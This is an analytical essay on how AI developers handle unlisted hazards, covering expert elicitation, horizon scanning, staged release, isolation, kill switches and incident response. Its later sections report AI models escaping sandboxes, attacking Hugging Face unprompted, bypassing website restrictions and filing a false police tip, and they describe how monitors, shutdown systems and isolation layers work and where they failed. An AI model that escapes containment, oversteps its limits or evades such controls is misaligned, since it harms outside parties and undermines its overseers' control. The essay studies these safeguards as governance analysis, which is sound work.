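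A belief about future discoveries is still more useful to a developer than a probability for the catch-all itself. "We will add a hazard to our list within two years" is a definite prediction that outsiders can later check. Like an estimate of the missing mass, though, it doesn't indicate how severe the hazard would be.

### How to ask experts about the remainder

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that physicians unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, an interviewer could divide "other hazards" into concentration of power, drone swarms, failures of systems that run infrastructure, and hazards nobody has named, among others. Each should be a separate category with its own estimate. In the original car study, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail within a branch made little difference, but people considered a branch more important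 when it was split into two.

Hill tested unpacking on 32 men with experience of planning searches, using a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. Those who considered five ways he could have left the search area raised their estimate of the chance that he was outside it from 19 to 22 per cent. Those who considered five segments inside the area lowered theirs from 16 to 14 per cent. The effect was small, and only 11 of the 32 showed it. Those 11 included 8 of the 16 most experienced planners, so experience did not prevent the effect.

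But when the planners estimated the probability of each exit route separately, the five figures added up to 72 per cent on average, nearly four times their original estimate for the whole. A developer could make the same mistake by asking experts about many unlisted hazards and adding up the answers. It would do better to have them divide a fixed total among the hazards, or to ask about each hazard and then ask again for an overall figure. Redelmeier and colleagues found that estimates for simple yes-or-no alternatives did not have this problem. One group of medical students put a heart patient's chance of surviving his stay in hospital at 78 per cent, and another put his chance of dying at 21 per cent, for a total of 99.

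Unpacking the remainder can also go too far. Hill warns that planners who dwell on the rest of the world might abandon the right area too soon, and suggests that half the team unpack the search area while the other half unpack the ways of leaving it. An AI developer could do the same by giving different lists to two randomly chosen halves of an expert panel. If the two halves agreed, the developer could have somewhat more confidence in the figure. If they gave, for example, 15 and 45 per cent, the developer should report both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement.

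Asking for a range is sensible, but developers should expect the ranges to be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. A higher estimate also may not change what anyone does. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon emissions from travel but had no direct effect on whether they switched from flying to the train. A developer would therefore need to decide in advance what it will do at each level of estimated unlisted risk.

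No published study appears to have tested any of this with experts on AI risk. The basic experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give half of a group of experts the four hazards in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* plus "all other hazards", give the other half eight hazards plus the same catch-all category, and compare their answers, as Fischhoff and colleagues did. This would measure the experts' consistency but not their accuracy.

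To test accuracy, researchers could ask experts what share of next year's AI incidents with losses above $1 million will come from hazards outside that list, then score the answers at the end of the year. Experts who did well would have earned some trust, at least for moderate harms, but they might still be poor judges of unimagined catastrophes. The mechanics and physicians discounted problems they would have recognised at once if reminded, and an interviewer cannot remind experts of a hazard that nobody has thought of.

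## Horizon scanning and the delay before a hazard is listed

A developer can search for the hazards missing from its list as well as estimate how much the list leaves out. Horizon scanning is a repeated, organised search for signs of new hazards, with a procedure for deciding which ones to act on. It cannot find a hazard that has left no sign, and even a hazard that many people have noticed can take years to reach a developer's list.

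### From a first sign to a threshold

Suppose a developer's support staff notice that hobbyists are using its model to fly ten drones at once. The developer gathers reports like this from as many places as it can, merges duplicates, and separates new hazards from new routes to a listed one. For each remaining report, analysts assess how harm could occur. In this case, they would ask who might arm such drones, which steps the model would make easier, and how many people could die. A named group then decides whether to list the hazard, and either sets a threshold or records why it did not.

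The Frontier Model Forum describes most of these steps. It reports that some developers study how people use released models and consult experts in fields that their frameworks don't yet cover. It recommends that analysts consider both what AI would contribute to a given catastrophe and how someone might misuse a given model's abilities. Its suggested criteria for adding a new hazard to a framework are much like OpenAI's and include a credible pathway to severe harm, but they don't require the harm to be measurable. The Forum doesn't specify how often to scan for hazards or set a deadline for deciding whether to add one.

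Campos and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer gives the reason in writing. This matters a great deal for new hazards such as drone swarms, because at first nobody has shown whether they are a serious danger. A developer would have to keep drone swarms in the assessment under this rule, but could easily leave them out of the framework under the Forum's.

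A written record also helps when circumstances change. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should show the scope and assumptions of a search, the methods used and every later revision. If the developer had rejected drone swarms because suitable drones cost too much, a later team could see the reason and reopen the decision when prices fell.

### Where the signs come from

In red teaming, testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour, usually of kinds specified in advance. Open-ended red teaming sets no such categories. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model can learn about biological weapons from papers that a user gives it, whereas analysts had assumed that any help it gave would come from its training. Testers who noticed this would have found a new route to a hazard that was already listed, but that would still be a reason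 to redo the risk assessment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores developers on testing that could reveal new hazards or new routes to known ones. It gives 70 per cent of the marks in this area for a developer's own testing and 30 per cent for testing by outsiders. Campos and colleagues add that developers should promise not to suppress what outsiders find, and suggest several rounds of triage so that only findings that hold up receive a full analysis.

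Red teamers see what a model does in days or weeks of testing. They are unlikely to see a harm that builds up over months, appears only among millions of users, or depends on a product that another company has yet to build.

Monitoring how people use AI can reveal some of those harms. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish data on where companies install models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Developers publish little of the first two. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic without a preset list, so it can help analysts notice unexpected uses. But a conversation rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

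Rare problems are also hard to pick out. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented). In a million users, it would flag 630 who show the signs and 9,993 who don't, so only about 6 per cent of the flags would be correct. The developer also has to know what to look for before it can build such a filter.

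Incident databases cover only harms that have already happened, and they over-represent incidents that attract publicity. They can show that a minor harm keeps recurring, which may be a warning of a larger one. Ziosi and colleagues list how to identify unprecedented events systematically as an open problem. They class it as a challenge to established risk management rather than a failure to apply it, so developers could not solve it just by copying other industries.

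Outside experts can describe a harm that has never happened, because they know what would be possible in their own field. A power grid engineer, for example, may see what an AI system could break. The choice of experts matters, since a panel of virologists will mostly think of harms involving viruses. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how developers search for unknown risks, and it mentioned expert workshops only at Meta. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it cited adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws, which are better suited to finding weaknesses in a model than new kinds of harm.

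Structured hazard analysis makes people consider possibilities they might otherwise skip, without needing an incident or an unusually imaginative expert. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system. In a chemical plant, "more" applied to pressure suggests a burst pipe. For a chatbot, "more" applied to conversation length suggests a user who talks to it all night, and "more" applied to agreement suggests a model that endorses a delusion.

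The team still has to choose the parameters, and it may omit the one that matters. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that such methods suit bounded, predictable systems better than general-purpose AI. The team can also use a fishbone diagram to work backwards from a harm to its possible causes, but the diagram is poorly suited to interactions such as competition between companies, where each company's choices change the others'.

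### Scans by governments and scientists

The broadest scientific scan is the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the evidence was changing too quickly for an annual report. The 2026 edition discusses AI companions and people's dependence on them, which developers' lists omit. The report summarises evidence but does not recommend policies, so someone else has to decide whether a hazard needs a threshold.

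Government institutes do more of their own testing, but most of their published work concerns hazards that developers already list, such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise that kind of risk. The institute has still looked more widely, reporting in December 2025 that about a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and about 4 per cent did so every day.

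China has updated its official list of AI risks every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards body, National Technical Committee 260, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use and those that follow indirectly. Its preface describes changes over the previous year, including more automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world. Annual revision limits how long a recognised hazard waits for the next review, but listing a hazard does not oblige a developer to hold back a model.

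Horizon scans in other fields offer some evidence of how well the method works. In 2009 William Sutherland and other conservation scientists chose 15 little-known issues that they thought could become important. A review ten years later judged that five, including microplastics, had major effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. This is a good record for the issues they chose, but it doesn't show how many important ones they missed.

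A scan can also identify a hazard and badly misjudge its size. The British government's 2017 risk register listed new infectious diseases separately from pandemic flu and put the possible deaths from them at up to 100. Covid-19 has since killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Although the register included the hazard, planning concentrated on flu.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Warnings about emotional attachment to chatbots are almost as old as chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and wrote in 1976 that even short exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in normal people.

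The modern warnings and the first reported harms came at nearly the same time. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In March a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. In August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother later sued the company behind the companion chatbot he had used. None of these cases proves that a chatbot caused a death, but together they justified an investigation.

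OpenAI noticed the hazard in its own testing. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, it described testers who spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The company said it would study emotional reliance further. Campos and colleagues recommend the same report as a starting point for open-ended red teaming. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This correlation does not show which came first, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

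When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, written after the launch, describes improvements on emotional reliance as work in progress. On 27 October OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

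The new tests followed a procedure much like a scan. OpenAI defined the types of harm, measured them, checked its definitions with outside clinicians, changed the model and measured again. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports 900 million weekly users, which at that rate would include about 1.35 million such people. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the definitions and graded these answers automatically. When clinicians judged answers on mental health, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

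Outsiders have since tested many more models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI systems and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes new research that found chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to refer people to help. Most tests have focused on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges, so slower harms such as dependence have had less attention.

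OpenAI announced standard tests for emotional reliance 31 months after the Belgian report and almost 15 months after its own observation. Most of the delay came between noticing the hazard and having a test for it. More frequent scanning would not have saved much time, because the signs were already public.

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Meta issued in spring 2026 still set no threshold for emotional dependence. The nearest listed hazard is manipulation, which OpenAI describes mainly as influence operations and election interference. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) limits it to misuse that could cause large-scale harm, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold exploratory. A lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone misusing it. Either list may change. Google promises to keep assessing whether other hazards could be severe, and Constantin reports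 that OpenAI has been rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* since August.

A developer can respond to a hazard without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These measures and the improvements to GPT-5 are a fair argument for handling harms such as emotional reliance outside a framework meant for catastrophes. But OpenAI's October announcement set no minimum score for release, so a future model could do worse on emotional reliance without breaking any published rule.

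### A simple model of delay

Suppose new hazards arise at a steady average rate of r a year, a developer scans every T years, and listing a hazard takes L years after a scan has found it. A hazard that arises at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for the next scan. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average wait gives the average number of hazards that exist but are not yet listed:

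average number unlisted = r × (T/2 + L).

With one new hazard a year, yearly scans and six months to list each one, the result is

1 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1.

With quarterly scans and three months for listing, it falls to

1 × (0.25/2 + 0.25) = 0.375.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how often new AI hazards arise. The formula also assumes that every scan succeeds. If each scan has only a probability q of finding a given hazard, the average becomes

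r × (T × (1/q − 1/2) + L).

| Chance that a scan finds a given hazard | Yearly scans, six months to list | Quarterly scans, three months to list |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.625 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.125 |

Frequent scans help most when each one is unreliable, but only if each scan has a fresh chance of finding the hazards that earlier scans missed. A team that consults the same experts and reads the same databases every quarter will probably miss the same things. If one new hazard appears each year on average, and one in five leaves no sign that the team could recognise, the number of unlisted hazards will grow by an average of one every five years, however often the team scans.

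The chatbot case suggests that listing can take much longer than six months. If L is 15 months, roughly the time between OpenAI's observation and its standard tests, yearly scans leave an average of 1.75 hazards unlisted. Scanning quarterly would reduce that to 1.375, and halving L while still scanning yearly would reduce it to 1.125. Revising the document need not take long. Anthropic brought three new versions of its framework into effect in ten weeks in 2026, so a developer in OpenAI's position would have gained more from building a test sooner.

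The model also gives a rough check on whether a reserve is large enough. Suppose that each unlisted hazard adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If one hazard is unlisted on average, the reserve of 2 in 100,000 from the earlier example is twice the average added risk. But hazards that arise at random sometimes cluster. With yearly scans and six months to list, three or more would be unlisted about 9 per cent of the time, and the reserve would then be too small. A single large hazard could also exceed the reserve, but the model doesn't cover this case because it counts hazards without accounting for their size.

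### False alarms and long lists

Faster listing means acting on weaker evidence, so some of the listed hazards will turn out to be harmless. Let p be the probability that a suspected hazard is real, F the cost of listing it if it isn't, and D the cost of failing to list it if it is. Listing is worthwhile on average if

p > F ÷ (F + D).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $2 million to build and that missing a real hazard would cause $200 million of harm. The developer should build the test if the hazard has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the developer also has to hold back a model, at a cost of $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 71 per cent. A single rule for listing therefore works badly. A developer can start testing on a suspicion and, unless the harm would be catastrophic, can wait for better evidence before it delays a model. If the harm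 were $50 billion, a 1 per cent chance would justify even the delay.

The developer bears most of F and the public bears most of D, so a developer that considers only its own share will list too few hazards, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

False alarms seem to be less common than critics of precaution suggest, at least in health and environmental regulation. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found that only four were. The others involved real risks, or risks that scientists had not yet resolved. However, regulators had usually acted on some evidence of harm in these cases, so the study provides little evidence about hazards that experts have merely imagined. The Frontier Model Forum's warning against becoming too speculative is about hazards of that kind.

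Long lists have drawbacks even when every entry is reasonable. The AI Risk Repository, a database compiled by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, opened in 2024 with 777 entries drawn from earlier lists. A team that spent two weeks investigating each one would need about 30 years. Many entries overlap, and sorting would remove most of them, but sorting also takes time and can remove the wrong ones. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that large taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. A developer with such a long list might feel less need to look for hazards missing from it.

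The better compromise is a long list of hazards to watch and a short list of thresholds, with a deadline for deciding whether each watched hazard needs a threshold. By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to start building a test for emotional reliance in August 2024, when its testers first noticed the problem. It had much less evidence for a threshold that could hold back a model, because the results of its four-week experiment were still seven months away.

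## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

A developer can limit the harm a model does without knowing what form the harm will take. It can restrict how many people use the model, how quickly the model acts or spreads, and the model's ability to take irreversible actions. Nuclear regulators similarly rely on barriers such as containment buildings, which hold in radioactive material no matter what damaged the reactor.

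### Exposure, speed and irreversibility

For a harm that affects users one at a time,

people harmed ≈ users × weekly rate of harm × weeks until the developer stops it.

Suppose an unforeseen flaw seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each week, and the developer takes ten weeks to notice and fix it (both figures are invented). If the developer released the model to 900 million people at once, the flaw would harm 90,000 of them. If it started with 1 million, the flaw would harm 100. Halving the delay would halve the number harmed in either case. The developer can limit the number of users and shorten the delay even if it knows nothing about the flaw.

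The formula works only for harms that stop when the model stops. An epidemic would continue, and nobody can recall the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Some harms also need no users. For example, one copy of a model in a laboratory can break into another company's computers. For these harms, the developer has to restrict what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any action that deletes data or moves money.

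### Triggers based on capability or training compute

General restrictions still need a rule for which models they apply to. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as TensorFeed summarises it, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common approximation is

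training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the Californian law would cover it. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, when no one could yet test the model for any hazard.

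Compute is a poor guide to hazards that depend on how people use a model. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, won its users' trust with almost no computing power. Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies run together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a group that size might be dangerous in ways a single copy is not.

A developer can decide which models need safeguards by their general capability. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The rule applies whatever the model's scores in biology or cyberattack. OpenAI did not explain how it compares a new model with Sol, which matters if the new model is much better at some things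 and worse at others.

This trigger would have covered a model that a stricter threshold missed. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face in July was about the size of Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High" for cyberattack, not "Critical". At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools.

### Staged release

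OpenAI described its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model starts in isolated research, moves to use by employees, and only then reaches the public. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees are using the model in their work, OpenAI relies on the model's own good behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring instead of isolation.

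Early stages can reveal problems that nobody designed a test for. OpenAI gave employees limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new evaluations based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

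A small stage can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for four weeks and none comes to serious harm. By the rule of three, the weekly rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 40,000 = 1 in 13,333.

A flaw that harms 1 user in 100,000 each week would have about a two-thirds chance of harming no one during this stage. After release to 900 million people, it would harm 9,000 a week.

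The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI offers some of its strongest abilities only to approved specialists, through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, one for the life sciences. This limits misuse that nobody has thought of, because criminals should find it harder to get access. But for the same reason, OpenAI learns little from these programmes about what criminals would do.

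Staged release is weakest against slow social harm from a widely used model. If emotional dependence takes a year to develop and the first users get the model three weeks before everyone else, they will show the harm only three weeks earlier. A developer would have to delay each model's general release for much of a year to get a useful warning. Other harms may not appear in a small group, such as a changed election result, which might happen if a hundred million people relied on one model for political news but not if a few thousand did.

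### Restricted access to the internet and tools

A model without internet access can't attack outside computers, send money, copy itself to another company's servers or do anything else online, including things nobody has thought to list. This makes isolation one of the broadest safeguards during training and testing. It doesn't prevent harm from what a model tells people, such as encouraging a delusion.

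OpenAI's models escaped isolation in July during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. They targeted Hugging Face without being told to, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, and began redesigning its controls so that one failure would not be enough to give a model unauthorised access.

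The upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, an agent in a restricted training environment found a gap and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also stopped running them with tools, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes, and decided to train a replacement for the model involved.

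OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to get through these layers, and they should find many gaps before a model in training does. But they can find only the weaknesses they can recognise, and a later model may be better at recognising them.

Anthropic's models had already caused similar trouble by leaving a test environment and breaking into three organisations. In September, Anthropic called their actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

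In October, Anthropic reported a broader set of unintended actions, this time on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions during both evaluations and internal use. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

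These actions were much milder than a break-in, so they don't contradict Anthropic's September assessment. But they show that a model can overstep its limits during ordinary tasks as well as in cyberattack exercises.

Isolation also has a drawback for safety. A developer that never evaluates a model on real websites learns less about how it behaves on them, and may find out only when employees or customers start using it. OpenAI's internal models can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI calls the move to internal use a large change in risk. Testing on realistic imitations of websites can reduce the problem, but the imitations may lack the feature that would have caused trouble.

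### Halting or withdrawing a model

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because these computers store recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, which include all of OpenAI's frontier research.

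The system can stop a job whatever the reason, so it works equally well for a hazard nobody has listed. It also corrects a fault from September. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes of the agent's escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. With an immediate decision and a 35-second halt, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes.

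Most of the time now goes to detecting a problem and deciding whether to pause. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The 35 seconds are about 1 per cent of that hour. OpenAI could save much more time by pausing first and investigating afterwards, although false alarms would then interrupt more research.

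Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for a person to decide to halt the model, but the filter needs a description of what to block, so it protects against unlisted hazards only when they involve one of those actions.

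A halt also works only if people have enough control over the system to enforce it. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance, points out that a company running agents on another developer's model can shut down only its own part of the system.

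US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. According to an article published by Lieu's office, the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. Although the switch could stop a model for any reason, the Act would let the government use it only for this one named hazard, and not against a model that did harm while working as intended.

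Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder than stopping a research job. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o. Many users protested, some because they felt attached to the model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A developer may therefore find it hardest to withdraw a model when the unlisted hazard is users' dependence on it.

### Incident response

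Some failures will get past all of these safeguards, and a developer can prepare for them without predicting what they will be. The developer needs people on call, records of what the model did, a way to warn those affected and a rule for deciding when to resume. OpenAI says it investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it publicly where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI also searches for unreported incidents.

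Harmless failures are worth investigating because, for an unlisted hazard, they may be the only warning before a serious failure. The people affected may still learn of a harmless failure late. In June, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September.

Incident response, like the reporting duties in the EU Code, can miss harm that builds up gradually, such as a decline in students' ability to write or in the public's trust in genuine photographs. To catch such harm, a developer could add a second trigger, for example by surveying users every year and committing to investigate if their answers change by more than a set amount. The developer would have to choose the survey questions, so this safeguard would still depend partly on naming the hazard.

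### What prompted the restrictions of 2026

OpenAI's listed threshold for cyberattack worked. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Most of the year's other restrictions, however, followed events that no threshold had covered.

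| 2026 | Restriction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model | Unexpected behaviour |
| July | OpenAI stops research runs with code or internet tools | Unexpected event (Hugging Face) |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security | Listed threshold |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both |
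| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unexpected event (escape from isolation) |
| October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Unexpected events |

Accounts of what caused the two-week pause differ somewhat. OpenAI's announcement cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. After the two weeks ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

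The table is good evidence that developers need safeguards that work without a threshold, but weaker evidence about unlisted hazards, because every restriction concerned cyberattack or models overstepping their limits. OpenAI had listed loss of control as a hazard in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, but failed to predict the event. A wholly new kind of harm might not set off a monitor that looks for unauthorised access.

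### The dispute over managing unknown risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a much more fundamental criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers write as if they understood AI systems far better than they do. The paper gives their own views, not those of the whole institute.

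They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those it cannot yet detect. They find that most frameworks attempt the first, some address the second only vaguely, and almost none provide for the third. They argue that established industries assume they have probably missed something important.

Collman and colleagues therefore want a developer to estimate its total risk, including the chance that it has failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability, and to halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They point out that Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, yet left out persuasion. They also criticise the company for deleting an earlier commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

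The review covered frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, and several details are out of date. OpenAI has now shown that it will pause, and it wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. But it regards full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity, and here it comes close to conceding MIRI's main point.

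Developers reply that nobody can acquire the missing understanding in advance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats safety as a science that advances through real use as well as theory. In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI adds that no fixed set of evaluations can predict all of a model's behaviour, so developers need gradual release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. It recommends that governments likewise set safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn.

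The case of the long-running model supports this reply. OpenAI discovered behaviour that its tests had missed while the problem was still easy to correct. An institute that had refused to run the model would not have learned about the behaviour, and a numerical estimate of unknown risk would not have revealed it either. Anyone producing the estimate MIRI demands would also face the difficulties that NASA's engineers and Toby Ord faced, with much less data.

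But learning from mistakes works only if the first serious mistake is survivable, and MIRI's argument is strongest here. Collman and colleagues stress that a bridge can collapse without killing a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. The September escape also suggests that learning can be narrow. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its isolation after July, but a model still found another way out. Collman and colleagues warn that when a system searches for weaknesses, covering 99 per cent of them may stop only 1 per cent of attempts.

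Developers have also sometimes been more confident than the evidence justified. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary as long as those safeguards held. Two months later, Anthropic suspended internet access because Claude had worked around restrictions.

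Adaptive frameworks are a reasonable way to deal with unlisted hazards that cause limited harm before they cause catastrophic harm, but a poor defence against a hazard that is catastrophic the first time it occurs. A developer cannot tell from experience with weaker models which kind it will face next, so the case for stopping gets stronger as models become more capable, even if every earlier mistake was small.

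### The cost, and when to lift a restriction

General restrictions add expense and delay to harmless work as well as dangerous work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, and says that its new security standards have caused great cost and delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents. The model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from its staff had also settled Erdős's conjecture, so the suspension interrupted useful mathematics while limiting an unknown danger.

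Delay can also make people less safe. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief time to use AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. That time gets shorter if one developer pauses while others continue. This is a good reason to give defenders early access but a weak one for a general release, which would also give attackers the tools.

A developer can lift a restriction tied to a known problem once the problem is fixed. OpenAI let work on Astra resume as it met the new security requirements, and it made ending the September pause conditional on checking its repairs and completing further adversarial tests. A restriction against unlisted hazards has no comparable condition for lifting it, because nobody can show that no such hazards remain. The developer may then keep it long after it stops being useful or, more probably, drop it when a competitor releases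 something better.

A developer could avoid both by deciding in advance how much experience it needs. For example, to support a limit of 1 serious harm per 100,000 users a week, it would need 300,000 user-weeks without one, which is equivalent to 100,000 people using the model for three weeks. It could then expand access without proving that no hazard was left. But three weeks of use would not reveal harms that take longer to appear, so the developer would also need a minimum period for each stage.

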